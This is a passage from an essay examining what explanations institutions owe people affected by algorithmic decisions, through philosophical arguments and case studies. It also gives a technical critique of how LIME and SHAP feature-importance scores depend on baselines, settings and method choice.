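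This makes the duty easier to meet in some ways. An agency must be able to explain its decisions when asked, but it need not write an explanation for each one. It can often explain the system as a whole, which is especially useful when decisions matter little individually but a great deal together, as when a social media platform chooses which posts to promote. It can also keep some explanations from the general public. Armed forces that use AI against an enemy, for example, should explain their decisions to elected representatives in a secure setting.

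Lazar calls the argument complementary to Vredenburgh's, which rests on the individual's interest in informed self-advocacy. But an explanation can meet the requirement of one argument without meeting that of the other. If a parliamentary committee learns in private how a fraud-detection system works, that may satisfy the publicity requirement, but a claimant wrongly flagged for fraud still has nothing to use in her defence.

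It is also unclear how much of this applies to Aisha's bank. Lazar counts credit decisions among the ways companies exercise power, but the strictest standards apply where the stakes are high and someone uses power to govern. A welfare agency clearly meets both conditions. Lazar argues that platforms do too, because they enforce rules on behalf of states or where states have made none. The bank is a more doubtful case because it is one lender among many and applies its own lending policy.

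### Reasons that people could accept

An institution can fully explain a decision without persuading the person it affects. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, considers a customer who asks a bank to justify refusing her a loan. The bank might cite the past success of its machine learning methods, the scientific rigour behind a psychometric test or even divine providence, and she might doubt any of these. Accountability becomes a formality if the bank's standards prevail, but letting hers prevail would mean that anyone with unusual views could veto even the most accurate and careful system.

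Binns's solution is public reason, the idea in political philosophy that rules must be justifiable by principles all reasonable people could accept, despite their disagreements about matters such as religion and morality. A decision-maker would have to defend both its factual assumptions and its values on such grounds. For instance, being a woman is correlated with safer driving but does not cause it. Whether an insurer may rely on that correlation depends partly on which kinds of evidence everyone should accept as a reason to treat people differently. People affected by a decision must also base their objections on principles others could accept. A tenant whom landlords used to favour because of his religion has no valid complaint when developers remove that bias from a scoring system.

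An opaque model may fail this test by default if its owner can say only that a neural network produced the answer. But Binns thinks a system's goal sometimes matters more than its workings. Knowing whether a search engine favours popular, authentic or novel results may be more important than knowing exactly how it finds them.

Lazar is less sure that reasons must be ones nobody could reasonably reject, and suggests that it probably matters more that they are on the public record so that people can object to them.

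Putting reasons on record is different from releasing information. A benefits office could publish its code, training data and error rates and still give a claimant no reason for stopping her payments. "Your bank statements show earnings you did not declare" is a reason because it connects the law to a fact about her, whereas "You resemble people who failed to declare their earnings" only compares her statistically with others. Access to government information mostly helps citizens take part in making the law, while access to reasons lets them check how officials apply it to them. This matters, the philosopher Thomas Christiano argues, because people disagree about justice and are biased in judging one another's interests, so they need to see that public institutions treat them as equals, as well as to be treated that way. An office that used an opaque model might still meet this need if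 it gave public reasons for adopting the model and left appeals to people who could give reasons for their own rulings.

### Is opacity wrong in itself?

Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* asks whether governments' growing reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions ("algocracy" means rule by algorithm). Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, treats Danaher's argument as the leading attempt to trace the threat to opacity, and finds it too simple. Volkov argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only because opaque government leads rulers to violate the public's rights or their own obligations. Algorithms do not seem to be bound by those obligations in the relevant sense, so anyone who thinks that rule by algorithm is illegitimate needs a new argument.

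Lazar's secret state is a possible counterexample, because it seems illegitimate even if it does nothing else wrong. One could reply that it does commit a further wrong, because its secrecy violates its citizens' right to hold it to account. But then every opaque government commits this wrong, and the objection makes little practical difference. Volkov's point about obligations would matter most if an algorithm oversaw a political system. Ministers, agencies and contractors choose and run the systems that governments use today, and they have obligations whether or not the software does.

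### How explanations can create dependence

In *Beyond Transparency* (*Journal of Politics*, 2025), Pamuk accepts that governments should explain their algorithms and asks which explanations would help citizens hold governments to account. She judges each kind of explanation by who gains power from it.

Counterfactual explanations appear to give power to the affected person by telling her what change would have reversed the decision. An immigration service might tell a woman that it would have granted her a residence permit if her bank balance had been higher. She now knows how to get the permit, but not the reasons for the decision or whether the procedure was reliable, so she has to take the advice on authority. Many changes might have reversed the result, and current methods usually report only a few, so whoever designs the method influences what she does next. If the designers pick the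 change they consider best for her, they are being paternalistic. If they pick the smallest numerical change, or choose at random, they may ignore her interests.

Pamuk imagines a child-protection system that tells parents to stop drinking, get mental health treatment and move to another home if they want to keep their child. They would have little choice but to obey, even if the advice made no sense to them. Human officials ask for similar things, but parents can argue with a person and are more likely to see the point of her demands. Pamuk also describes a feedback effect in which people who follow the advice fit the model's patterns better, making the model more accurate and harder to reform.

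Much of this power comes from the state's authority to remove children, which it would still have if it explained nothing. Parents who know what would change the decision are probably better off than parents who must guess, and Pamuk agrees that correct counterfactuals widen people's options. Her objection is strongest when a counterfactual is the whole explanation, because it then attributes the refusal to something about the person and leaves the rule unquestioned.

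Technical transparency means disclosing a model's design and using technical methods, including feature-importance scores, to explain its outputs. Pamuk argues that this gives laypeople too much technical detail and too little help interpreting it. They have to rely on experts, as officials often do, and these experts frequently work for the companies that built the systems. The experts choose what to simplify and what to leave out, and they make moral judgments about what counts as bias. Citizens cannot vote out these contractors as they can a government.

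Pamuk's main example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. When someone reports a concern about a child in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the tool calculates a risk score from records on matters such as health, homelessness and jail. Call screeners use the score, along with their own judgment, to decide whether to send an investigator. The county has been unusually open about the tool, releasing data, describing its methods and commissioning outside evaluations. Researchers still disagree about whether it is biased. Its designers reported that it reduced racial bias, while other researchers found racial disparities in its predictions that were mitigated only because screeners distrusted the predictions. According to Pamuk, county officials never publicly defended their goals and trade-offs to the families most affected.

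A public hearing would have let those families object to the goals, but settling the factual dispute about racial disparities would still have required data and experts to analyse it. Pamuk's proposal also needs such experts, since officials cannot honestly defend a system's effects on society until someone has measured them.

### Five things officials could justify

Pamuk distinguishes five parts of an automated decision that officials might defend. Her most developed example is the algorithm that assigned grades for A-levels, the British school-leaving exams, after the government cancelled them in 2020 because of Covid-19. The algorithm used each school's past distribution of grades, a ranking of its students based on their teachers' predictions, and past exam results in the subject. Pamuk notes that it was not a machine learning system.

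As a rough example of how this could go wrong, suppose one in twenty chemistry students at a school usually gets an A. If this year's class has twenty students, the algorithm will tend to give one A, to the top-ranked student. The second-ranked student may get a B even if she would have earned an A in the exam.

| What officials could justify | The question about A-level grades |
|---|---|
| The individual decision | Why was a B appropriate for this student? |
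| The decision rule | Why should her grade depend on her rank and her school's past results? |
| The metric the system optimises | Why try to match the grades of earlier years? |
| The training | How did the developers build and test the algorithm, and how well did it meet that aim? |
| The effects on society | Which students and schools lost out, and was that acceptable? |

Counterfactuals and technical transparency mostly deal with the individual decision and the decision rule. Pamuk focuses on the metric, the training and the social effects, and uses the term "system-level justification" for a public defence of these. Such a justification covers the data, the algorithm, the people who operate it and the outcomes.

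She has two reasons for this choice. First, a learned rule may be nonintuitive, so that officials understand no better than the parents why, for instance, shopping habits should predict harm to a child. But the officials can explain what they set the model to predict and which mistakes they most wanted to avoid, because people made those choices. Second, introducing a learned model resembles adopting a new policy. It sorts people in new ways and leaves some better off and others worse off, and existing law may not settle whether the result is fair.

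Almost 40 percent of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools had the biggest reductions. Such a student would have learned from a counterfactual that she needed a higher rank, which might have led the students the system treated worst to work even harder. A list of variables would have shown that school size mattered, but not whether this reflected a real pattern or a flaw in the design. Pamuk argues that the most useful explanation was the government's account of its aims, which were to limit grade inflation and preserve past averages. The public could connect those aims to the students who lost out and to the officials responsible. Protests followed, and the head of the exams regulator and the most senior civil servant at the education department resigned.

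The case is good evidence that people can use this kind of explanation, but it was an easy one. The algorithm was simple, and it gave many students disappointing grades at once, which they could compare with their teachers' predictions. It is hard to know how much of the anger came from the government's explanation and how much from the grades. Families whom a child-welfare tool singles out one at a time, over several years, would find it much harder to notice that they had anything in common.

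### Who sets the standard?

Pamuk also uses the A-level case against Lazar. The education secretary had authorised the algorithm, it followed rules, and it did not discriminate on any legally protected ground. In her view it therefore passed Lazar's tests, but the public was still right to object. She classes Lazar's approach as what the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron calls forensic accountability, which judges conduct by established norms. She prefers Waldron's agent-centred kind, in which an agent answers to a principal who can decide what standards to apply. In a democracy, the citizens are the principal.

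This is a little unfair to Lazar, who treats substantive justification as a separate requirement. A grading system can follow proper procedures under proper authority and still serve a bad end. Lazar also wants officials to reveal the value judgments hidden in a system's design so that the public can reject them. But Pamuk is right that checking the grading system's procedures and authority would not have shown whether protecting past averages was worth the harm to good students at state schools.

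Pamuk argues against Binns that public reason leaves citizens too little to do. If the test is what every reasonable person would accept, philosophers or officials can apply it on behalf of idealised citizens, and actual citizens merely receive the result. She would let officials give controversial, even partisan, reasons, which citizens would then contest in legislatures, public hearings, the press and the streets.

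But people with little political power may lose that fight. In March 2025 the US State Department announced "Catch and Revoke", a policy of using an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for support for "Hamas or other designated terrorist groups" and revoking their visas. There were reportedly 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half. Pamuk rightly asks how the developers defined terms such as "pro-Hamas", whose speech they used as training data, and how they weighed wrongly revoking a visa against missing a terrorist sympathiser. But the students cannot vote, and a government might answer every question candidly and satisfy most voters. Binns's test would at least require reasons that the outvoted could accept. Pamuk leaves violations of rights to the courts, which would have to apply the established norms that she finds insufficient elsewhere.

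### A wrong decision under a defensible system

Suppose Aisha's bank publishes an excellent system-level justification. The bank explains that the model predicts serious default, that the developers tested it on recent applicants, and that no group suffers more than its share of wrong refusals. It also admits that 200 of every 1,000 applicants it refuses would have repaid, and explains why a lower cutoff would do more harm. Even if all of this is true, a clerk could have typed 50 instead of 30 in Aisha's file, and she could not learn of the error from the bank's statement. She might even find it harder to get a hearing, because the bank could reply that it had always admitted to making some mistakes.

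That would be a bad reply. The bank defended errors that come from the limits of prediction, which it can reduce only by making other people somewhat worse off. It did not defend getting an applicant's debts wrong. A precise public justification would help Aisha make this distinction once she had found the mistake. She could also hold the bank to any promises made in the justification. If the bank had told the public that a member of staff checks every disputed figure, and nobody checked hers, she would have a strong complaint. Since Pamuk counts the people who operate a system as part of it, officials defending a public system ought to defend its appeals procedure as well.

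She still has to find the mistake first, and for that she needs the figure in her own file. The same is true of a student who loses her visa because the tool flagged a post in which she quoted a slogan to condemn it. The developers' definition of "pro-Hamas" might help her lawyer show that the tool misread the post, but only if the government told her which post it flagged.

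## What does a feature-importance score say, and how much depends on who computes it?

Besides the figures in her file, the bank could send Aisha a breakdown of her score. Suppose its model gives the average applicant a 0.86 chance of repaying and gave Aisha 0.74. The breakdown might list her debt-to-income ratio at −0.14, her income at −0.03 and her years in the same job at +0.05, which add up to the difference. Each of these numbers is a feature-importance score, or feature attribution. Software can produce such a list for almost any model, however complex, because it only has to feed inputs to the model and record the outputs.

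Aisha would probably conclude that the bank rejected her application because of her debts and would have approved it if they had been lower. Whether this conclusion is justified depends on how the bank calculated the numbers and on facts about the model that the numbers don't include.

### How LIME and SHAP work

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", imitates a complicated model with a simple one that only has to be right near a single person. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* To explain Aisha's refusal, the program invents a few thousand applicants by randomly changing some of her features. It gets the bank's model to score each of them and gives the most weight to those most like Aisha. It then fits a linear model to the weighted results and reports the coefficients. In symbols, the explanation is

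ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

with

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]², summed over all z in Z

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here f is the bank's model and x is the list of Aisha's features. Z is the set of invented applicants, z is one of them, and z′ is a simplified yes/no description of z, recording for instance whether z has the same debt ratio as Aisha. G is the family of simple models the program may choose from, and g is one of them. Usually g is linear, so g(z′) = w · z′, which means that g multiplies each simplified feature by its coefficient in the list w and adds the results, normally with a constant. These coefficients are the feature-importance scores. D(x, z) is the distance between Aisha and z, and σ (sigma) sets how quickly the weight πₓ(z) falls as that distance grows. L is the total weighted error when g imitates f, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity,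 such as the number of features with a nonzero coefficient.

Ribeiro and his co-authors acknowledged the main weakness, which is that there may be no faithful linear imitation of a model that is highly non-linear even for cases close to the person's. They suggested measuring how well the imitation fits and giving users that figure too.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows from the theory of cooperative games. A formula known as the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players according to what each one adds, and SHAP treats the features as the players. It starts from the model's average output when nothing is known about Aisha, then reveals her features one at a time and records how the average moves. Because the size of each move depends on which features came earlier, SHAP averages over every possible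 order:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over all S ⊆ F without i

In this formula, φᵢ is the score of feature i, F is the set of all features, and S is any group of features that leaves out i. |S| and |F| are the numbers of features in S and F, and the exclamation mark means a factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S have Aisha's values and the rest take their values from a baseline, which is a reference person or population. The first bracket is the share of all orders of the features in which exactly those in S come before i, and the second is the change in average output when i is added to S. The scores always add up to the gap between Aisha's output and the baseline average, as they do in her breakdown.

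The main mathematical argument for SHAP is a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that assign each feature one number and add the numbers up, only SHAP's formula has three desirable properties: the scores sum to the model's output, an absent feature gets zero, and if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much in every combination, that feature's score does not fall. But the theorem applies only after someone has chosen v, which means deciding what it means for a feature to be absent.

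### Two rules with the same scores

A small example shows how little the scores can reveal. Suppose a lender checks three yes/no conditions: a permanent job, low debts and an address in a favoured postcode. In the reference population, each condition holds for half the people, independently of the others, so all eight combinations are equally common. The applicant meets none of the three conditions.

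Rule 1 approves anyone who meets at least two conditions. Rule 2 approves anyone who meets exactly one or all three. Each rule refuses this applicant, and each approves half of the population. To calculate her SHAP scores, one reveals her conditions one by one and tracks the chance of approval:

| Conditions revealed as unmet | Chance of approval, Rule 1 | Chance of approval, Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
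| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| One | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Two | 0 | 1/2 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

Under Rule 1, revealing one unmet condition lowers the chance by 1/4, revealing a second lowers it by another 1/4, and revealing the third changes nothing. Each condition comes first in two of the six possible orders, second in two and third in two, so its score is the average of these changes, (−1/4 − 1/4 + 0) / 3 = −1/6. Under Rule 2, revealing the first two conditions changes nothing and revealing the third lowers the chance from 1/2 to 0, so each condition's score is (0 + 0 − 1/2) / 3, which is also −1/6.

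So the applicant gets the same three scores under either rule, although she would need to do different things to get the loan. Rule 2 approves her if she meets one condition but not if she meets two, and Rule 1 does the reverse. She also can't tell from the scores whether she has a good ground for complaint, since Rule 1 is a defensible policy but an applicant judged by Rule 2 could fairly call it absurd.

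Rule 2 is artificial, because no lender would approve someone with a permanent job but refuse her if she also had low debts. But it shows that the same scores are compatible with opposite answers to the question of what would have changed the decision, so nobody can work out the answer from the scores alone. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves a related result for yes/no rules with any number of conditions. It defines a condition as relevant if it appears in at least one minimal set of facts that is enough to fix the decision. For some rules, an irrelevant condition gets a larger Shapley score than a relevant one.

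### The same rule with another baseline

Now keep Rule 1 and the same applicant, but compare her with one approved person instead of the whole population.

If that person meets all three conditions, the calculation starts from certain approval. Removing the first condition leaves two, which is still enough for approval. Removing the second turns approval into refusal, a change of −1, and removing the third has no effect. Each condition is removed second in a third of the orders, so each scores −1/3.

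If the reference person meets only the first two conditions, removing either one is enough to produce a refusal. Whichever is removed first is assigned the whole −1, so the permanent job and the low debts score −1/2 each. The postcode scores 0 because neither the applicant nor the reference person has a favoured one.

| Baseline | Permanent job | Low debts | Favoured postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with all eight combinations equally common | −1/6 | −1/6 | −1/6 |
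| An applicant who meets all three conditions | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| An applicant who meets only the first two | −1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |

Every row is correct, but each is the answer to a different question, such as why the lender refused this applicant when it approves half of the population, or why it refused her when it approved that particular person. Someone who saw only the last row would naturally think that the postcode had played no part. They would be wrong in one important respect, because the applicant would have got the loan despite her debts if she had had a permanent job and a favoured postcode.

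Real lenders have no obvious baseline. Aisha's bank could compare her with its average applicant, its average borrower or someone who only just passed. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) observes that tables of personal data rarely contain a neutral reference point, and that switching between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally shift the scores. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) works out reasons for refusing credit by comparing a refused applicant with people who passed. It notes that when the scores add up exactly to the gap, this proves only that they account for the chosen comparison, not that the comparison was appropriate.

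### A general limit

One might hope that the trouble comes from toy rules and disappears in real models. A result from 2022 suggests that richer models make it worse. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider someone who wants to know how a model responds when one feature changes a little. She might be choosing between two hypotheses, that a higher income would raise her score and that it would lower it. She knows her feature-importance scores and may apply any test to them she likes. The sensitivity of her test is the probability that it detects a falling model when the model falls, and its specificity is the probability that it accepts a rising model when the model rises, both taken for the least favourable model. Tossing a coin achieves 1/2 on each. The theorem states that

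specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

for every test that uses only the scores, which is exactly what guessing achieves.

The proof uses the fact that, for any behaviour near a person and any score, some model has both. This is possible because the scores must add up to the gap between the model's output for that person and the baseline average, so they depend on how the model treats people unlike them. Two models can give the same outputs for everyone similar to Aisha but very different scores for her, or different outputs for all of those people but the same scores for her.

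The theorem covers only methods whose scores add up in this way and which, when a model is a plain sum of separate effects, score each feature as if it stood alone. SHAP meets both requirements, but LIME does not. The feature has to vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values, so the yes/no example above illustrates the gap but is not an instance of the theorem. The baseline has to include some people outside the small range of interest, and the class of possible models has to be rich enough to combine any local behaviour with bends elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition, but linear models don't, and SHAP describes a linear model correctly.

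The theorem is also about the worst case, which might never arise in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this in two ways. They took a simple family of one-feature models, axⁿ − x with a drawn at random, and showed that under mild conditions the score has the wrong sign for the feature's actual effect between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one about credit approval, and tested whether the scores predicted the effect of raising or lowering a feature by up to a tenth of its range. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients, which use only the model's behaviour near the person's own data, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but there was no way to know in advance when they would.

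In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, revised November 2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could treat other people, beyond what the decision already revealed. They prove that SHAP scores are uninformative if all one knows about the model is that it is a decision tree of some size, but informative if one knows that the tree is shallow. LIME-style gradients likewise become informative once there are limits on how steep and how curved the model can be. They conjecture that such explanations can be useful for everybody only if the model was simple to begin with.

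The two rules show how much a guarantee about the model can add. If the lender promises that meeting a condition never counts against anyone, its rule must be monotonic. That excludes Rule 2 and leaves Rule 1 as the only yes/no rule that refuses this applicant and gives her three scores of −1/6, so she could reconstruct the entire policy from her scores. Scores from a real model with thirty features would not reveal the whole policy, but an applicant who receives them should still ask what the lender can guarantee about the shape of its model. Without a guarantee, her own intuitions help only a little. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that if a LIME explanation conflicts with a sound intuition, such as that asking for a larger loan should not help, the conflict shows at most that the model is inaccurate for some cases close to hers.

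*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes a different solution, which is to score groups of features. It proves that when features are correlated, separate scores for single features fail even on very simple functions, and that group scores can succeed in those cases. Its method therefore builds the groups into the model from the start, so it cannot help a person refused by an existing model.

### When features overlap

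Unlike the three conditions in the example, a bank's features are not independent of one another. Income, debts and postcode tend to be correlated, so whoever computes the SHAP scores has to choose how to fill in the features that SHAP treats as unknown. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) showed that both of the usual methods cause difficulty.

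A conditional calculation fills in values that are typical of people who share Aisha's known features, so a feature can receive a score without affecting the model's output if it helps to predict a feature that does. This may be useful to an auditor looking for stand-ins for race, but it also makes the scores depend on how the lender records its data. Suppose a lender approves only people with both a permanent job and low debts, each true of half the population, and an applicant has neither. The average chance of approval is 1/4, so each condition scores −1/8. If the lender adds a field for employment status that always matches the job field, each of the three fields scores −1/12. The lender's decisions stay the same, but the two employment fields together now have twice the score of the applicant's debts, rather than the same score.

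An interventional calculation fills in the unknown values without regard to the known ones. It gives a score of zero to any feature the model doesn't use, but it also runs the model on people who could not exist, such as someone with no debts and a debt-to-income ratio of 50 percent. The training data included no such people, so the model's outputs for them are arbitrary, and those outputs feed into Aisha's scores. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP conditionally but proposed estimating it by assuming that features are independent, so the SHAP scores that common software reports may not match the original definition.

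Kumar and colleagues also doubt that additive scores are a good way to describe a model whose features work in combination. If a model multiplies three independent features that each average zero, a person with the values 1, 2 and 10 gets an output of 20, and each feature scores 20/3 despite their different values. A large positive score also doesn't show whether increasing a feature would help. In another of their examples, the model has only one feature, and a person already has the value that gives the highest output. The feature's score of +2 might encourage her to increase it, but any change in either direction would lower her result.

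Overlap causes a further problem when a bank retrains its model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give a computer-checked proof that if two features are statistically interchangeable, no ranking can at once reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and put every pair of features in order. In an example close to Aisha's case, they consider income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated in lending data. When one type of model is retrained twenty times on the same data, with only the random starting point changed, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half. They found some instability of this kind in 68 percent of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

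They recommend averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models, which cuts such reversals to below 1 percent but produces ties between interchangeable features. This is an improvement for a developer studying a type of model. It is less suitable for a refused applicant, because the rankings describe a feature's importance across many people, and 24 of the 25 models in the average had nothing to do with her refusal. She could at least learn from a tie that the bank could as easily have named the other factor.

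### How much the methods disagree

The choice between LIME and SHAP also matters, as do the settings within each. LIME can distinguish Rule 1 from Rule 2, but its result depends on the width σ. If the program uses all eight combinations of conditions, and the squared distance from the applicant is the number of conditions a person meets, then with σ = 0.5 almost all the weight falls on people who meet one condition or none. The coefficient for meeting a condition is 0.04 under Rule 1 and 0.93 under Rule 2. With σ = 2, the eight combinations are weighted more evenly, and the coefficient is 0.49 under Rule 1 and 0.02 under Rule 2. An applicant under Rule 1 would learn from the narrow setting that the conditions hardly matter and from the wide one that they matter a great deal. In a sense both are true, because meeting one condition does not get her the loan but meeting two does.

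Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often explanation methods disagree on real data. They interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against refusal in another. The researchers then applied six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to models trained on records of American defendants and German loan applicants. For a neural network trained on the defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger for the loan data, which had twenty features instead of seven. The researchers also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked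 which they would rely on. In 86 percent of responses, the practitioners either used a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that much of this disagreement is only apparent, because methods that use different baselines or fill in missing features differently are calculating different quantities and should not be expected to agree. It proposes treating a difference between two methods as a real disagreement only if both explain the same output with the same features, fill in missing values in the same way, and have run long enough to be accurate. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) similarly attributes the conflicts to different mathematical aims and argues that every claim of stability should name the method it concerns. *GRANITE* (2026) applies the same diagnosis in a tool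 that searches for regions of the data where the choice of method makes no difference.

This defence is mathematically sound, and it shows that the methods aren't simply broken. It helps Aisha less, because her question about why the bank refused her didn't specify a value function. If several precise questions fit her vague one, somebody has to choose among them.

The defence also doesn't cover everything researchers have measured since. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, kept the model, the person and the method fixed and ran the software again. In one case, a model refused a loan with high confidence. One run's top three features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration, and the next run's were savings, current account status and credit history. The cause is largely sampling. Exact SHAP scores require a calculation for every combination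 of features, and the number of combinations doubles with each new feature. Programs therefore take shortcuts, such as drawing perhaps 100 people at random as the baseline. On smaller datasets, retraining the model usually changed the scores more than rerunning the explanation did, but on larger ones rerunning the explanation changed them more.

More computation can reduce sampling error. In one of Hwang and colleagues' tests, computing explanations for 9,000 people took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds each, so a bank with one disputed refusal could run the calculation many times or use a far bigger sample. It should be wary of shortcuts that only make the scores look stable. Replacing the baseline population with a few typical profiles made the scores more repeatable, but they could then differ sharply from the ones the full population gives.

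Feature-importance scores also depend on how somebody prepares the data. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that routine steps, such as recording age in bands instead of years, can change the explanation of a refused loan. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) grouped one continuous feature into bands without changing the model. This noticeably changed the SHAP scores of between 45 and 94 percent of people without changing their predicted class, but the order of the features hardly changed, and the top three stayed the same. LIME's scores shifted less than SHAP's relative to their normal variation between runs, mainly because that variation was 2.5 to 4.6 times as large as SHAP's.

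Overall rankings can also agree in part. On a credit-risk dataset with 17 features, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that LIME and SHAP shared eight of their top ten features. The order matched much less closely, and LIME's top feature, owning a home outright, ranked eleventh under SHAP. A bank that sends applicants ten factors would therefore send mostly the same ones with either method, but if it sends only the main reason, that reason might depend on the method.

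### Who gets to choose

Conflicting explanations are a nuisance to a developer looking for faults in her own model, but they occasionally help, since each may expose something different. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that being able to choose among explanations is dangerous when the people who provide and receive them want different things. A bank that has refused an applicant would prefer that she not contest the decision. If the law obliges the bank to explain, it will look among the many available explanations for one that is hard to attack.

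The paper examines four choices the bank makes, which are the method, the settings, the model and the reference data. For one person in a dataset on incomes, one version of SHAP gave much of the weight to the first feature, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the most to the ninth. Models that make nearly the same decisions can also have different explanations. On a medical dataset, a linear regression and a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) agreed on 94 percent of predictions, yet their SHAP scores differed even for a patient on whom they agreed. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) has since isolated this effect by comparing only cases in which the models' predictions match. In a constructed example with two groups of people, changing the reference data from everybody to a person's own group moved almost all the importance from one feature to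 the other.

These methods measure different things, so an expert might object to comparing them directly. Bordt and colleagues agree that the methods differ and say this supports their argument. A complicated model has no single true reason for a decision that an explanation could be checked against, so an outsider can prove that the bank chose a convenient method, but not that it chose the wrong one. As the baseline table above shows, a lender that did not want to discuss postcodes could easily compare the refused applicant with someone who has a job and low debts but a postcode that also counts against them. The postcode would then score zero, and every number the lender sent her would be correct. Researchers have shown that a dishonest provider can go further and manipulate explanations so that a discriminatory model appears harmless.

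This argument shows only that a bank could choose its baseline strategically, and many banks probably accept their software's default. But an applicant cannot tell from her scores which her bank did, so the explanation gives her little reason to trust a bank she already suspects of a mistake.

A regulator could remove some of this freedom by prescribing one method and one baseline for all lenders, or by requiring them to publish the settings they used, as the reporting checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* would have them do. Applicants could then at least compare explanations from different banks. Banks would still choose their own models, since they have many legitimate grounds for preferring one accurate model to another. A standard baseline would also suit some people's questions better than others'. Neither measure would supply the information that even a correctly computed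 score leaves out, such as the cutoff and the reasons for the lender's decision rule.

Bilodeau and colleagues, like Bordt and colleagues, recommend querying the model directly. One test applicant who meets exactly one condition is enough to show whether the lender uses Rule 1 or Rule 2. Real models need more queries. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 would show, with over 90 percent reliability, whether a reasonably smooth model responds to small changes in a set of ten features, and a computer can easily run that many. Bordt and colleagues add that an outside examiner who can query the system no longer needs the bank's explanations, and that the examiner should design the queries. If the bank chose the queries and decided which results to pass on, it would regain much of the freedom it had when it chose the baseline.

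## What does a challenge need that feature-importance scores leave out?

Suppose a regulator settles the disputes about method by prescribing one technique and one baseline, and the bank applies them honestly, running the calculation until the results are stable. Aisha gets the same breakdown as before, in which her debt-to-income ratio (−0.14) does the most to bring her down to 0.74. Every number is correct, but she still cannot tell from them whether the bank should have refused her.

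### The cutoff and the rule

The bank lends above 0.80. If the cutoff were 0.70, she would have her mortgage, but her three scores would be the same. So she cannot tell from them whether she missed by a little or a lot, and has no basis for arguing that the bank is too strict.

Even if she knew the cutoff, she would not know how the model combines the facts about her. The 0.14 for her debt ratio is an average over many comparisons with other applicants, so she cannot add it back and conclude that lower debts would have raised her score to 0.88. Correcting her ratio could change the score by a different amount, which might or might not be enough to overturn the refusal.

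Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, trace the difficulty to the difference between a prediction and the decision based on it. A feature can move the prediction a long way without affecting the decision. Their example has three features, each present or absent. In terms of a loan, these could be three warning signs: a missed payment, high debts and a recent change of job. The lender calculates a risk score

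Ŷ = A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃

where A₁, A₂ and A₃ are 1 if the missed payment, the debts and the job change are present, and 0 if not. It refuses anyone who scores 1 or more.

An applicant with all three signs scores 22. Compared with somebody who has none, her SHAP scores are 6 for the missed payment, 6 for the debts and 10 for the job change. (The job change adds 20 points when it comes last, 10 when it comes second and none when it comes first, so it averages 10.) Yet the job change can never affect the decision, because it adds points only if one of the other signs is present, and either of those already brings the score to 1. She would naturally start with the largest number and might spend weeks proving that she never changed jobs, but the lender would still refuse her even if she were right.

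The lender could instead run SHAP on the decision, counting a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0. The missed payment and high debts then score 1/2 each, and the job change correctly scores 0. Under this rule, either a missed payment or high debts is enough for a refusal, so she has to disprove both. If the lender refused only people who had both, the scores would be the same, but she would need to disprove only one. Knowing that the rule is monotonic helped in the earlier two-rule example, but it would not help her here because both rules are monotonic. In another example from the paper, a feature scores 0 even though removing it alone would reverse the decision, because its effects cancel out across the different orders in which features are added.

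### The same gaps in real data

Fernández-Loría and his co-authors found these effects in real loan data as well as in invented examples. They trained a logistic regression, a simple model in which each feature pushes the estimate in only one direction, on 71,938 loans from Lending Club, a peer-lending platform. They simulated a lender that refuses anyone whose estimated chance of default is above 23 percent, and ran SHAP on its decisions.

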